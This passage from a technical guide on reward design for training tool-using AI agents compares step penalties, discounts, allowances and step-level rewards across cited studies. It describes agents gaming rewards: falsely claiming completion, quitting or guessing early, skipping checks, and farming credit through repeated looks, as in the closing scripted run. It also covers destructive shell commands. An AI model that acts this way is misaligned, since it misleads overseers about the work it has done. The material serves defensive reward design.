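| Success-only discount | A success loses 0.5 × the share of the 25-step limit used | 0 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Here the quick failure scores higher than the slow success only under the flat penalty. That happens when the penalty for the extra steps exceeds the reward for success. At 0.02 per step it can't happen within 25 steps, but for a coding agent with a limit of 150, a difference of just over 50 steps is enough. An extra penalty of 0.5 for a false claim would lower the quick failure's score to −0.65, below that of the slow success. It wouldn't help if the agent had surrendered instead, because surrender doesn't incur that penalty.

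Long failures also score differently under the three designs. A run that fails after 24 steps scores −1.20 under the flat penalty, −0.60 with the allowance and 0 under the discount. An agent that quits at step 3 instead raises its score by 1.05 under the flat penalty and 0.60 with the allowance, but gains nothing under the discount.

A deduction that applies only to successes also needs a limit. If successes lost 0.05 per step with no lower bound, the slow success would score −0.20 and the quick failure 0, so the failure would outscore the success by more than it does under the flat penalty. The discount in the table keeps the slow success above the quick failure because it never removes more than half the reward.

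### Penalising only unnecessary calls

A flat penalty does less harm if it applies only to wasted steps, but the designer then needs a way to identify them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used a second model to do this. Their agent could search the web or run Python. During training, every factual question carried a label that looked like a web-index reference, and the agent learned to search when the label appeared. On school mathematics problems, its search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without. They then trained it with a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that the second model marked as unnecessary, whether or not the final answer was right. The search rate on labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

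Each condition had only one training run of 30 steps. The results with the penalty cover only mathematics, where the agent never needs to search, so they don't show whether it still searched when it had to. The penalty is also so large that a correct answer with three unnecessary calls scores −0.5, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls.

The judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary. In the earlier alarm example, looking at the alarm before deciding how to finish was worth 0.26, so a 0.5 penalty would make the agent stop looking. Designers who use this method should tell the judge to accept a check after the last change.

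### An allowance before the penalty starts

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 simulated services, such as banking and email. Each task came with a reference solution. If the reference uses $m$ calls, the agent gets a free budget of $B = m + \lceil 0.5m \rceil$ calls, and a run with $n$ calls loses

$$0.15 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\, n-B)}{B}$$

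On a four-call task, the first six calls carry no penalty, and each further call reduces the reward by 0.0125. Completing one of four required steps earns 0.125 from the main part of the reward, so finding a missing step offsets the penalty for up to ten excess calls. The penalty also applies to failed runs, but an agent still within the six-call budget has no penalty to reduce by quitting.

To test the effect of the slack, they set the budget equal to the reference solution and retrained a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of multi-step tool use, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations.

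| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward, with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| No penalty for excess calls | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 |

A budget with no slack did worse than no budget at all, plausibly because an agent that doesn't know the reference solution needs some calls to explore. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues regenerated the training data with another model, the first score fell by 6.4 points, nearly as much as it did when they removed the slack.

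About 8% of the training examples had no suitable tool. On these, the agent received a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. This rewards abstention, but it doesn't require the agent to say that it can't do the task, and an invented answer without a call also receives 1. An agent that makes one exploratory call gets the same zero as an agent that makes ten. The rule therefore suits requests that the agent can tell are impossible from the list of tools, but not tasks that it has to try first. On BFCL questions with a missing function, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.0 to 29.0 after training, while an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5. The abstention reward was one of several changes, so its share of either gain is unknown.

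### A discount on successes only

Zeng and colleagues took models that already overused tools and continued training them with a new reward. A wrong answer scored −1, and a correct one scored 1 minus 0.05 for each tool call. With a limit of 16 calls, a correct answer always scored at least 0.2, well above a wrong one. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77. The next table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests, with calls per problem in brackets.

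| Test | 7B, completion reward | 7B, with discount | 32B, completion reward | 32B, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Average accuracy barely changed. The largest fall, on AIME 2024, was 10 answers out of 240, which could be due to chance. But the saving in calls may depend on the training settings. When Zeng and colleagues compared group sizes and sampling temperatures, in what they describe as a study of the same reward, the agents still made 4.7 to 5.1 calls per problem.

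A success-only discount removes the incentive to fail quickly, but it can still encourage an early guess. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent has five turns to answer a question with a tool. A correct answer keeps 76% of its reward after two turns but only 30% after five, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If an agent has a 40% chance of being right at turn two, answering then gives it an expected 0.304 of the full reward. That is slightly more than the 0.30 it would earn by taking three more turns, even if they made it certain of the answer.

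In general, if the discount leaves a success worth $d_1$ now and $d_2$ later, and a false claim loses $W$, continuing pays when

$$q\,(d_2 + W) > p\,(d_1 + W)$$

With $W = 0.5$, the agent in this example should keep working. A gentler discount would have the same effect.

#### FrogNano's logarithmic discount

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, combine a free allowance with a success-only discount. They trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent that ends a run by replying without a tool call. If the agent writes $n$ tokens in a completed, successful run, and $N$ tokens are free, the reward is

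$$R(n) = 1 - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \ln(n/N)\big)$$

Each doubling of length beyond the allowance lowers the score by the same amount. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.2, a run of $2N$ tokens scores 0.86 and one of $4N$ scores 0.72. The thousandth extra token therefore lowers the score less than the first, so legitimate solutions that run long keep most of their reward.

A run that solves the task but reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time earns 0.5, and every failure earns 0. Suppose two of eight runs finish successfully within the allowance, two solve the task but are cut off, and four fail. The cut-off solutions get an advantage of +0.30. If they scored 0, their advantage would be −0.58, and training would discourage them even though they solved the task. Oddly, the half credit doesn't shrink with length, so with $\alpha = 0.2$, a completed success of more than about 12 times the allowance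 would score less than a cut-off one.

Kim and colleagues also drop any group in which every run passes the tests, even if the runs differ in length. Otherwise length would be the only difference within such a group, and even a tiny discount would have full influence, like the tiny step penalties described earlier.

The agent trained for five rounds, with the token discount introduced in the third. Compared with the end of the second round, it wrote 19% fewer tokens per run on a fixed set of repair tasks, and its success rate rose from 53.4% to 58.3%. But its steps per run increased from 30.2 to 33.7, and reached 62.9 by the end of the fifth round. Each round also added new training tasks, and the fifth had a larger step limit, so the discount wasn't the only influence. Still, a designer who wants fewer steps should count steps, because under a token discount the agent may take more steps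 and write less in each.

#### Waiting until the task is familiar

Some designs penalize long runs only once successes are common. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains an agent to judge code, reduces a run's reward for length only if the run scores at least 0.9 and is long for its group, and if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. In a comparison with the penalty always on, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) instead compares successful runs with one another and gives shorter ones a larger share of a bonus. If only one run succeeds, it gets half the bonus regardless of its length.

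### How tool use collapses

Comparing runs with one another risks teaching the agent to make no tool calls at all. OTC-PO, an earlier method, measures each run against the fewest calls in any correct run in its group, so the target tightens as the agent learns to use fewer calls. A single lucky answer from memory sets the target to zero. Once every run makes no calls, the group has no run showing that a call would have helped.

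When Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter research agent with OTC-PO in *CARE-PO*, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per run after 300 training steps. In a longer training run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not show this collapse. *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell under OTC-PO, by 14.2% in one case, though the two methods had different call limits in its comparison. *SlimSearcher* (2026) likewise measures each run's resource use against the lowest among successful runs, so its target can tighten in the same way.

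CARE-PO fixes a budget for each task before training. A model reduces a known successful run to its essential calls, and a second prompt checks the result. The cost $u$ of a run is the number of calls divided by this budget, with exact repeats counted twice, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent never found. A correct answer then earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how steep the curve is. Take a budget of four calls, $\gamma = 1$ and complete evidence. A correct answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four, 0.62 after eight and 0.50 after twenty. A correct answer with no calls and no evidence earns 1.00, so guessing from memory brings no bonus.

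A failed run can earn up to 0.30 in partial credit for evidence. The same curve can raise this to 0.45, which is still below the worst success. In general, if the curve ranges over $1 \pm \lambda$, the largest partial credit must be below $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ to keep every failure below every success.

Ye and colleagues also add the known successful run to each training group. If all eight of the agent's own runs fail without making a call and score 0, they provide no training signal by themselves. Adding a successful run that scores 0.6 gives each failure an advantage of about −0.35, so training moves the agent away from making no calls.

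#### Results by model size

A "low" effort tag in the prompt selects a steeper curve and a "high" tag selects a flatter one, so one model learns two modes. The table shows success on GAIA, a set of research questions that need several tools, with calls per question in brackets.

| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
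| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6), before the collapse | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

Results on four other sets of questions were less favourable. Most of these questions need only two facts, so there are few calls to cut. The 4B and 27B models showed no significant loss, but the 9B model did worse on all four sets at both low and high effort. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. The known solutions for the training tasks had 7 to 12 calls, and the 9B model seems to have learned to cut calls there and kept doing so on questions where each call mattered.

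### When a step penalty is justified

The case for penalizing each call is clearest when calls cost money. If a call costs one cent and a solved task is worth two dollars, a penalty of 0.005 per call against a completion reward of 1 matches the real tradeoff. The penalty should also apply to failed runs, because their calls cost just as much.

Long contexts are a related reason for penalizing steps, since the model reprocesses each tool result on every later turn. For the 9B model at low effort, 59% fewer calls meant 67% less text to process. Long runs also slow training, which was the main reason for FrogNano's discount.

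Penalising repetition targets loops more precisely than a success-only discount or a flat penalty. In CARE-PO's 9B model, more than half of the saved calls came from runs that had previously used all 20 available calls, and almost all of those runs had failed. A success-only discount doesn't affect failed runs. A flat penalty does, but it also discourages genuine attempts at hard tasks. Dupty and colleagues' repetition penalty also led their agent to see more distinct situations during training. *Long-MDR* (2026) penalises repeated searches in every run, but penalises idling, looping and reaching the limit only in failed runs. Its rewards for valid runs can't fall below zero, so these penalties affect only runs that would otherwise receive a positive reward.

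### Sizing it from the longest legitimate solution

The designer should start from the longest run that solves a task without waste, including a final check. If that run takes $n_{\max}$ steps and giving up scores 0, the earlier threshold for a flat penalty implies that the agent should attempt the task only if its chance of success is above $c\,n_{\max}/R$. A penalty for a wrong finish would raise this threshold. To set $c$, the designer can choose the lowest chance at which the agent should still try and solve for $c$. For a 20-step solution and a 10% chance, $c$ is $0.005R$.

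An allowance of unpenalized steps permits a larger penalty on each step after it. If the allowance is 20 steps and the limit is 25, a penalty of 0.04 per step removes at most 0.2 from any run. Where task lengths vary widely, each task needs its own allowance, for instance one and a half times the length of its reference solution. If there are no reference solutions, the designer can read the untrained agent's longest successful runs and set the allowance from those with no obvious waste. The allowance should stay fixed during training so that it doesn't tighten as the agent's runs get shorter.

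Designers should also measure how much waste there is before penalizing steps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports smaller savings for 3-billion-parameter models than for 7-billion-parameter ones, because the smaller models made fewer redundant calls. But Zeng and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model increased its tool use especially fast, so model size alone is a poor guide to the amount of waste.

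### Telling lost checks from saved steps

A drop in tool calls is not necessarily a bad sign. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the strongest agents made fewer calls than the weaker ones, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. To judge whether a drop is harmful, the designer has to check which calls the agent stopped making.

The most direct evidence is whether the agent tests its work after its final edit. Kim and colleagues compared passing and failing runs on the same coding tasks and found that the passing runs were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include such a test. If the share of runs with a final test falls as runs get shorter, and false completions rise, the penalty is probably removing checks. The share of FrogNano's runs that included some verification rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% for the final agent.

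Labelling a sample of calls from before and after training can show losses that the total success rate can miss. When Ye and colleagues did this for the 9B model at low effort, a judge model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new, and 21% as necessary. The total success rate on GAIA hardly changed despite the loss of necessary calls.

Hard tasks need separate attention, because an agent can drop its checks on easy ones without getting more answers wrong. The number of tool calls should rise with difficulty. At low effort, the trained 9B model made only about 0.22 more calls for each extra call the untrained model made on a question, so it still worked longer on harder questions, but by much less. If that figure approaches zero, or all the runs in a group start to make the same small number of calls, the designer should lower the penalty before tool use collapses.

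## Choosing between a completion reward alone and added step-level rewards

The agent learns from a completion reward only when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail. The penalties and bonuses from the earlier sections still apply when all attempts succeed or all fail, and they are then the only training signal. The case for adding them therefore depends heavily on how often that happens.

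### What a small penalty does when every run agrees

Suppose the phone agent fails a task eight times, and two of the runs lose an extra 0.1 for leaving early. The mean reward is −0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the two runs that left early get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. As in the earlier examples, the size of the penalty cancels out, so a penalty of 0.01 or 1 would give the same advantages.

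The table compares this group with two others. In the first, all eight runs set the alarm correctly, but two take four extra steps to check it, at a penalty of 0.001 per step. In the second, six runs succeed, two fail, and the reward has no added terms.

| Group of eight runs | Advantages with the division (two runs, six runs) | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, two leave early | −1.73, +0.58 | −0.075, +0.025 |
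| All succeed, two check their work | −1.73, +0.58 | −0.003, +0.001 |
| Six succeed, two fail | −1.73, +0.58 | −0.75, +0.25 |

The division makes training discourage the two careful runs as strongly as if they had failed the task. Without it, a failure counts 250 times as much as the check.

There is some evidence that skipping the division helps. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, the simulated personal apps described earlier. The model completed 71.3% of ordinary test tasks when trained without the division and 61.9% when trained with it. They suggest that the division gives too much weight to tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Each figure comes from one trained model, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

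Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a formula for how much of the signal an added term supplies. They write a run's reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the completion reward, $\Phi$ is the added term and $\beta$ is its weight. Within a group of runs on the same task,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If every run has the same outcome, the terms containing $O$ are zero, and the standard deviation is $\beta$ times that of $\Phi$. Dividing by it cancels $\beta$, which is why the size of the penalty made no difference above.

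The penalty's weight matters in a mixed group, where some runs succeed and others fail. Suppose three of eight runs succeed and two of the five failures lose 0.1 for leaving early. The variance of the total reward is then the sum of 0.234 from the completion reward, 0.002 from the penalty and 0.019 from twice their covariance. The completion reward supplies 92% of the variance, and the penalty only changes how the failures rank against each other. A designer who wants to keep an added term in this minor role can skip dividing by the group's standard deviation or drop the groups in which every run has the same outcome. If those groups are dropped, however, the agent learns nothing from its hardest tasks, where every run fails.

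### Penalties for conduct that the outcome does not show

The final result doesn't always show whether an agent met every requirement. Li and Shi study agents that make phone calls for people, where a call outside business hours may be unacceptable even if it settles a billing dispute. Their method keeps the completion reward and adds fixed rules that software checks at every step. An action receives a penalty if it breaks a rule and a credit if it meets an outstanding obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. Each penalty or credit applies only to the text of the action that triggered it. The software normalises these step rewards separately from the completion reward before combining the two.

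One experiment on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks with shell commands, added a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree. Over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, violations fell from 3.71 per run with the completion reward alone to 0.66 with the penalty. The success rate was 12.2% with the completion reward alone and 9.7% with the penalty, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The agent trained with the penalty issued about 13 productive commands per run, compared with about 4 for the agent trained without it, so it hadn't simply become passive.

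The result was very different when the only reward signal was a penalty. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step. They penalised every step that produced an error and gave no reward for progress or for a finished proof. Success fell to about zero in all three training runs because of the inaction trap, in which an agent avoids errors by attempting nothing. Adding a reward for good steps prevented this collapse in only one of three runs, whereas three reward designs without any penalty avoided it in every run.

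They draw four rules for designing penalties, which carry over to the finish signal as follows.

1. Penalise a specific action that software can verify, never a lack of progress. Calling terminate(success) with the weekday repeat unset is such an action. A penalty for every "unproductive" step is not, because the agent can avoid it by taking no steps.
2. Keep the completion reward as the reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
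3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action. If the agent loses reward for claiming success without looking at the saved alarm, it should gain a little for looking. The credit should be available once, so that the agent can't collect it by looking again and again.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes performs the right action, and choose a target it can't fake. Li and Shi add a few scripted demonstrations at the start and phase out the step rewards once the agent complies.

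Under the fourth rule, designers should also avoid letting a model judge compliance. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with verdicts from a copy of the agent's own model. The copy caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. The agent trained on its verdicts never succeeded, while the one trained on the fixed rules succeeded 33% of the time on average over three training runs. The standard deviation was 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, so the test is better evidence against the judge than for the fixed rules.

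Their strongest result comes from an agent that failed about nine tasks in ten, so it is unclear whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. Li and Shi also chose the rules by hand, and none of their experiments involved live calls. The results are also harder to apply to false completions, because their penalties cover behavior that doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, while finishing too early usually makes it fail. When a group includes both successful and failed runs, the completion reward already discourages premature finishes. The penalty contributes most when all the runs fail and some of them report failure honestly.

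Rules can also fail to capture what a task requires. In airline customer service, success depends on working out what the customer wants and is entitled to. Generic rules about confirming before acting led the agent to stop taking risky actions at all. Rules based on the airline's own policy avoided this, but on average they did no better than the completion reward alone.

### Credit for verified progress

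The Lean checker also reports how many goals remain in a proof, so software can credit each step that reduces the number. Li and Shi call this credit a potential, but unlike in potential-based shaping, the agent keeps the reward for partial work when a run ends. The credit can therefore rank failed attempts. Li and Shi compared the two rewards on algebra theorems, using the same optimiser and five training runs per setting.

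| Model | Reward | Training iterations to reach 90% success | Training runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Completion only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4B | With progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B | Completion only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B | With progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

The credit made training faster and more reliable. It didn't raise final success, which was close to 100% in every training run that survived.

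The same idea failed in software repair, where the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that a patch fixes. Two-thirds of the 48 repairs had only one failing test, so the share was the same as the completion reward. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 attempts, so every progress score was zero and the added reward gave the model nothing to learn from. Li and Shi point out that a designer can detect this problem before training by scoring a few dozen runs of the untrained agent.

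A reward also can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. In one of their tests, writes to a protected file failed silently unless the agent had first read an access list and requested permission. The untrained agent never read the list, even when the prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. One demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on all new examples. Similarly, if a phone agent has never opened the weekday repeat menu, penalizing it for finishing without doing so won't teach it where the menu is.

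Proof writing also differs from phone use in that an agent gains nothing by declaring a proof done early, because a proof is finished only when no goals remain. An agent with a finish signal could stop halfway and keep the credit it had earned, as in the earlier alarm example, unless the penalty for a false claim outweighed that credit.

### A step-level reward that lowered success

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained airline customer-service agents that look up and change reservations. Their first step-level reward gave 1.0 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. It subtracted 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call. The table shows success in 200 simulated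 conversations.

| Reward | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Completion only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| First step-level reward | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Calibrated step-level reward | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Part of the explanation lies in how the training method combined the rewards. It compared the reward at each turn with the rewards at the same turn in other runs, then added the advantage for the final outcome:

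$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_{i}$$

Here $A^{I}_{i,l}$ is the turn advantage of run $i$ at turn $l$, $A^{O}_{i}$ is the run's outcome advantage, and $K$ is the number of turns. In failed runs, a lookup had a turn advantage of about +0.05 and an outcome advantage of about −0.87. Training therefore discouraged lookups, which the designers had meant to encourage and every successful run needed.

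Modecrua and colleagues emphasize this misalignment but attribute only 5% of the 14-point gap on the larger model to it. They attribute 25% to training signal on turns that didn't matter and 70% to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the completion-only run. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against step-level rewards in general. The training algorithm also mattered. The same model trained on the completion reward with ordinary group-relative training scored 54.0%, no better than with the faulty step rewards.

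#### The calibration procedure

The remedy is to base each step reward on recorded runs:

1. Collect runs with the current agent, and sort every turn into a category such as exact match, lookup or error.
2. Measure how strongly the presence of each category correlates with success.
3. Set the category's reward in proportion to the correlation, or to zero if the correlation is negligible.
4. Compute the advantages that training would use, and check that each category gets the intended sign.
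5. Repeat until no sign is wrong, which took two or three rounds.

Modecrua and colleagues found that lookups were equally common in successes and failures across 5,952 runs, so they cut the reward for lookups from 0.3 to zero. Database changes outside the reference solution were slightly more common in failures, so they changed the reward for those from 0.1 to −0.1. They also improved the software that matched calls to the reference solution, removing 23.5% of the false matches.

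The advantage formula also changed. The new version combines a reduced form of the old outcome advantage with a completion reward that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per turn, counting back from the end. In the discounted part, the last turn gets 0.9 of the completion reward and a turn ten steps earlier gets 0.31. For an agent that ends its own runs, this puts most of the credit or blame near the finish call, which helps if the agent stopped too soon but not if it made an early mistake, such as setting the wrong time.

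The calibrated reward beat the completion reward by 1.5 points on the larger model, or three conversations out of 200. On the smaller model, 66.7% is the top of a reported range that starts at 59.1%. Calibration evidently repaired the damage, but these results don't show that the calibrated reward is better than a completion reward.

An action may accompany success without causing it. In FrogNano's runs, final tests were correlated with success, which might justify a small reward for testing, but perhaps agents whose work is already going well simply have more to test.

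### Rewarding each step for being correct

Another kind of step-level reward compares every action with a recorded demonstration. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes agents for phones and websites that were first trained this way. At each recorded screen, the model predicted the next action and earned reward for the correct action type, screen location and text. The share of correct steps rose throughout this stage, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell, on both phones and the web.

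An agent can be accurate at each step and still fail often. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes only 36% of 20-step tasks. Predicting from recorded screens also gives it no practice at recovering, because the next screen is always the one the demonstrator reached. Errors in the finish signal are especially easy to miss, because it is only one action out of twenty and an agent that always stops too soon could still score well on the other nineteen.

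Ant Group therefore added a stage in which the agent completed whole tasks on real devices, with the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}\,R_{\text{comp}}\,\eta^{(T-T_{\min})/T_{\min}} - \lambda\,n_{\text{unparseable}}$$

$R_{\text{comp}}$ is the completion reward, $T$ is the number of steps, $T_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest success in the group, and $\eta$ is at most 1. A success that takes twice as long as the shortest one keeps a fraction $\eta$ of its reward. Only unparseable output is penalized separately, so there is no longer any step-by-step scoring. The target length can decrease as runs get shorter, as in the tool-use methods of the previous section.

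Step-level rewards work better when every step produces something that software can test as a finished answer. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a program, see one failed test and try again. Each attempt is a complete program, so hidden tests can score it, and a good next attempt can repair any earlier mistake. The researchers trained the models to maximise only the score of the next program, starting from recorded histories. This raised the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models on new problems by 9.0 and 6.2 points, and both did better than models trained on whole multi-turn runs.

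Here the step reward is a completion reward given at every turn. Most agent tasks don't have this structure. When an agent is setting an alarm, for example, opening the clock app produces no alarm to test, and if the agent deletes the user's other alarm, it may not be able to restore it in the next step.

### How far a completion reward goes alone

The AppWorld agent of Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues received one reward at the end of each run, after calling a function to declare the task complete. It had no step, format or early-exit penalties. Training on only 24 scenarios raised its success rate from 39.2% to 71.3%, nearly ten points above OpenAI's much larger o1 model.

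Several habits that designers often try to reward separately improved as a by-product. The agent looked up the documentation about 60% more often, and it used invented placeholder values, such as a dummy password, about a sixth as often. It also gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Poolside explicitly penalised giving up, whereas here the agent gave up less because persisting earned more reward at the end.

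The reward, though, was the share of the task's tests that the final state passed, rather than simply 1 or 0, so failed runs could earn different rewards. That gives some of the benefit of a progress reward without scoring individual steps. It also gives credit for unfinished work, so an agent that stops with three of four tests passing earns 0.75. An agent that quits at once would presumably earn some credit too, because some of the tests check that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have.

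A binary reward can be enough when the agent starts with some competence. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained agents that operate websites and call exit() when they finish. After learning to imitate expert runs, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 20.6% of test tasks. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise raised this to 44.8%. WebRL, which trains a separate model to judge outcomes, scored slightly lower, at 42.4%.

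Wei and colleagues show that a web agent can learn from a completion reward alone. Modecrua and colleagues cite this work as evidence for a stronger claim, that sparse rewards outperform dense ones for web agents. But its main comparison is between training methods that differ in much more than how often they give rewards, and Wei and colleagues mention step-level shaping as a possible extension.

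*OpenWebRL* (2026) adds only a penalty for repeated format errors to the completion reward. A run earns a positive reward if it succeeds and follows the required format, a negative reward if repeated format errors end it, and zero otherwise. If seven of eight runs fail with zero reward and format errors end the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 when the group's mean reward is subtracted and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation. The agent can therefore learn to keep its output readable before it has solved any task. Because all other failures score zero, the penalty gives it no new reason to quit early.

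### The case for finer rewards

A completion reward is the same whether the agent succeeded through sound reasoning or luck. In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), small models learned games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model's reasoning before its moves shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Models sometimes earned high rewards after reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. *RAGEN* concludes that agents need finer rewards that take the reasoning into account.

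Their evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. They applied a small penalty for missing reasoning tags but left rewards for the quality of reasoning or for partial correctness to future work. It is also unclear whether the lost reasoning mattered in these games. Models trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 21.5% for models trained with it, and did better than those models when the symbols changed.

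The study is more useful for its warning signs. In one game, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at training step 40, long before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards postponed the collapse from about step 100 to 140, and training only on the top half prevented it. These tasks have mixed outcomes, so a completion reward provides the most training signal on them.

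*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for a heavily shaped reward. A small program tracks the agent's progress through a task and shows the agent a short summary at each step, and it also computes the rewards. In WebShop, buying a product ends the run, so the purchase is the finish signal.

| Event in WebShop | Reward |
|---|---|
| Buying exactly the right product | +3.0 |
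| Choosing a required option, such as the size | +0.15 |
| Having chosen all the required options | +0.10 |
| Buying before choosing all the required options | −0.25 |
| Choosing a wrong option | −0.10 |
| Going from one action to another and back again | −0.10 |
| Returning to a product or detail page already seen | −0.08 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

If the completion reward were scaled to 1, the penalty for a premature purchase would be 0.083 and the step penalty 0.0033. In an ordinary run, a correct purchase outweighs all of the many added terms. The tracker can also recognise a premature purchase exactly, because the instruction lists the required options.

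After imitation training, an 8-billion-parameter model bought the right product 62.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the completion reward alone raised this to 72.2%, and the full reward raised it to 76.8%. The completion reward accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.6 points represent 23 of 500 purchases. This difference is less than twice the sampling error and comes from a single training run of each kind. Xie and colleagues also removed the progress rewards, the error penalties and the step penalty one at a time, and each removal lowered the success rate.

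The quality of the reward terms seems to matter a lot. When a language model wrote both the tracker and the reward rules, imitation reached 61.2% success, almost as high as before. But reinforcement learning then raised success only to 65.8%, well below the result for the completion reward with the hand-made tracker. The experiment changed the tracker and the rewards together, so the rewards may not be the only cause.

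Together, these studies support starting with a completion reward that distinguishes between the ways an episode can end, and adding other reward terms only when evidence from the logs justifies them.

| What the untrained agent's runs show | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Many tasks have both successes and failures | Completion reward, with the endings ranked as described earlier |
| Most tasks always fail, but some attempts get verifiably further | Add credit for progress, or grade the final state |
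| Most tasks always fail, and no attempt gets further than another | Use easier tasks or demonstrations |
| Successful runs break rules that the verifier doesn't check | Add penalties for those specific actions |

### Testing a reward on recorded runs

Most mistakes in a reward can be found before any training. The designer can compute the reward that each run logged at the start would have received, using several attempts per task. Successes should rank first within every task, and false claims of completion should rank below honest reports of failure.

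Recorded runs show only what the current agent does, so the designer should add a few scripted runs that try to exploit the reward. For example, a designer might give 1 for a correct claim of completion, −0.5 for a false one and 0 for surrender, with a penalty of 0.02 per step, then add 0.1 for each look at the saved alarm to encourage checking.

| Run | Steps | Looks | Reward | Reward if only one look after the last change counts |
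|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim | 8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correct claim | 20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Surrender | 12 | 1 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| False claim | 6 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| False claim, scripted | 25 | 17 | 0.70 | −0.90 |

The original reward ranks the four recorded runs correctly. Only the scripted run shows that an agent could earn more reward by continuing to look at a wrong alarm than by slowly setting the right one. Other scripts worth including would have the agent finish at once, repeat a harmless action until the limit, or undo and redo a step that earns credit.

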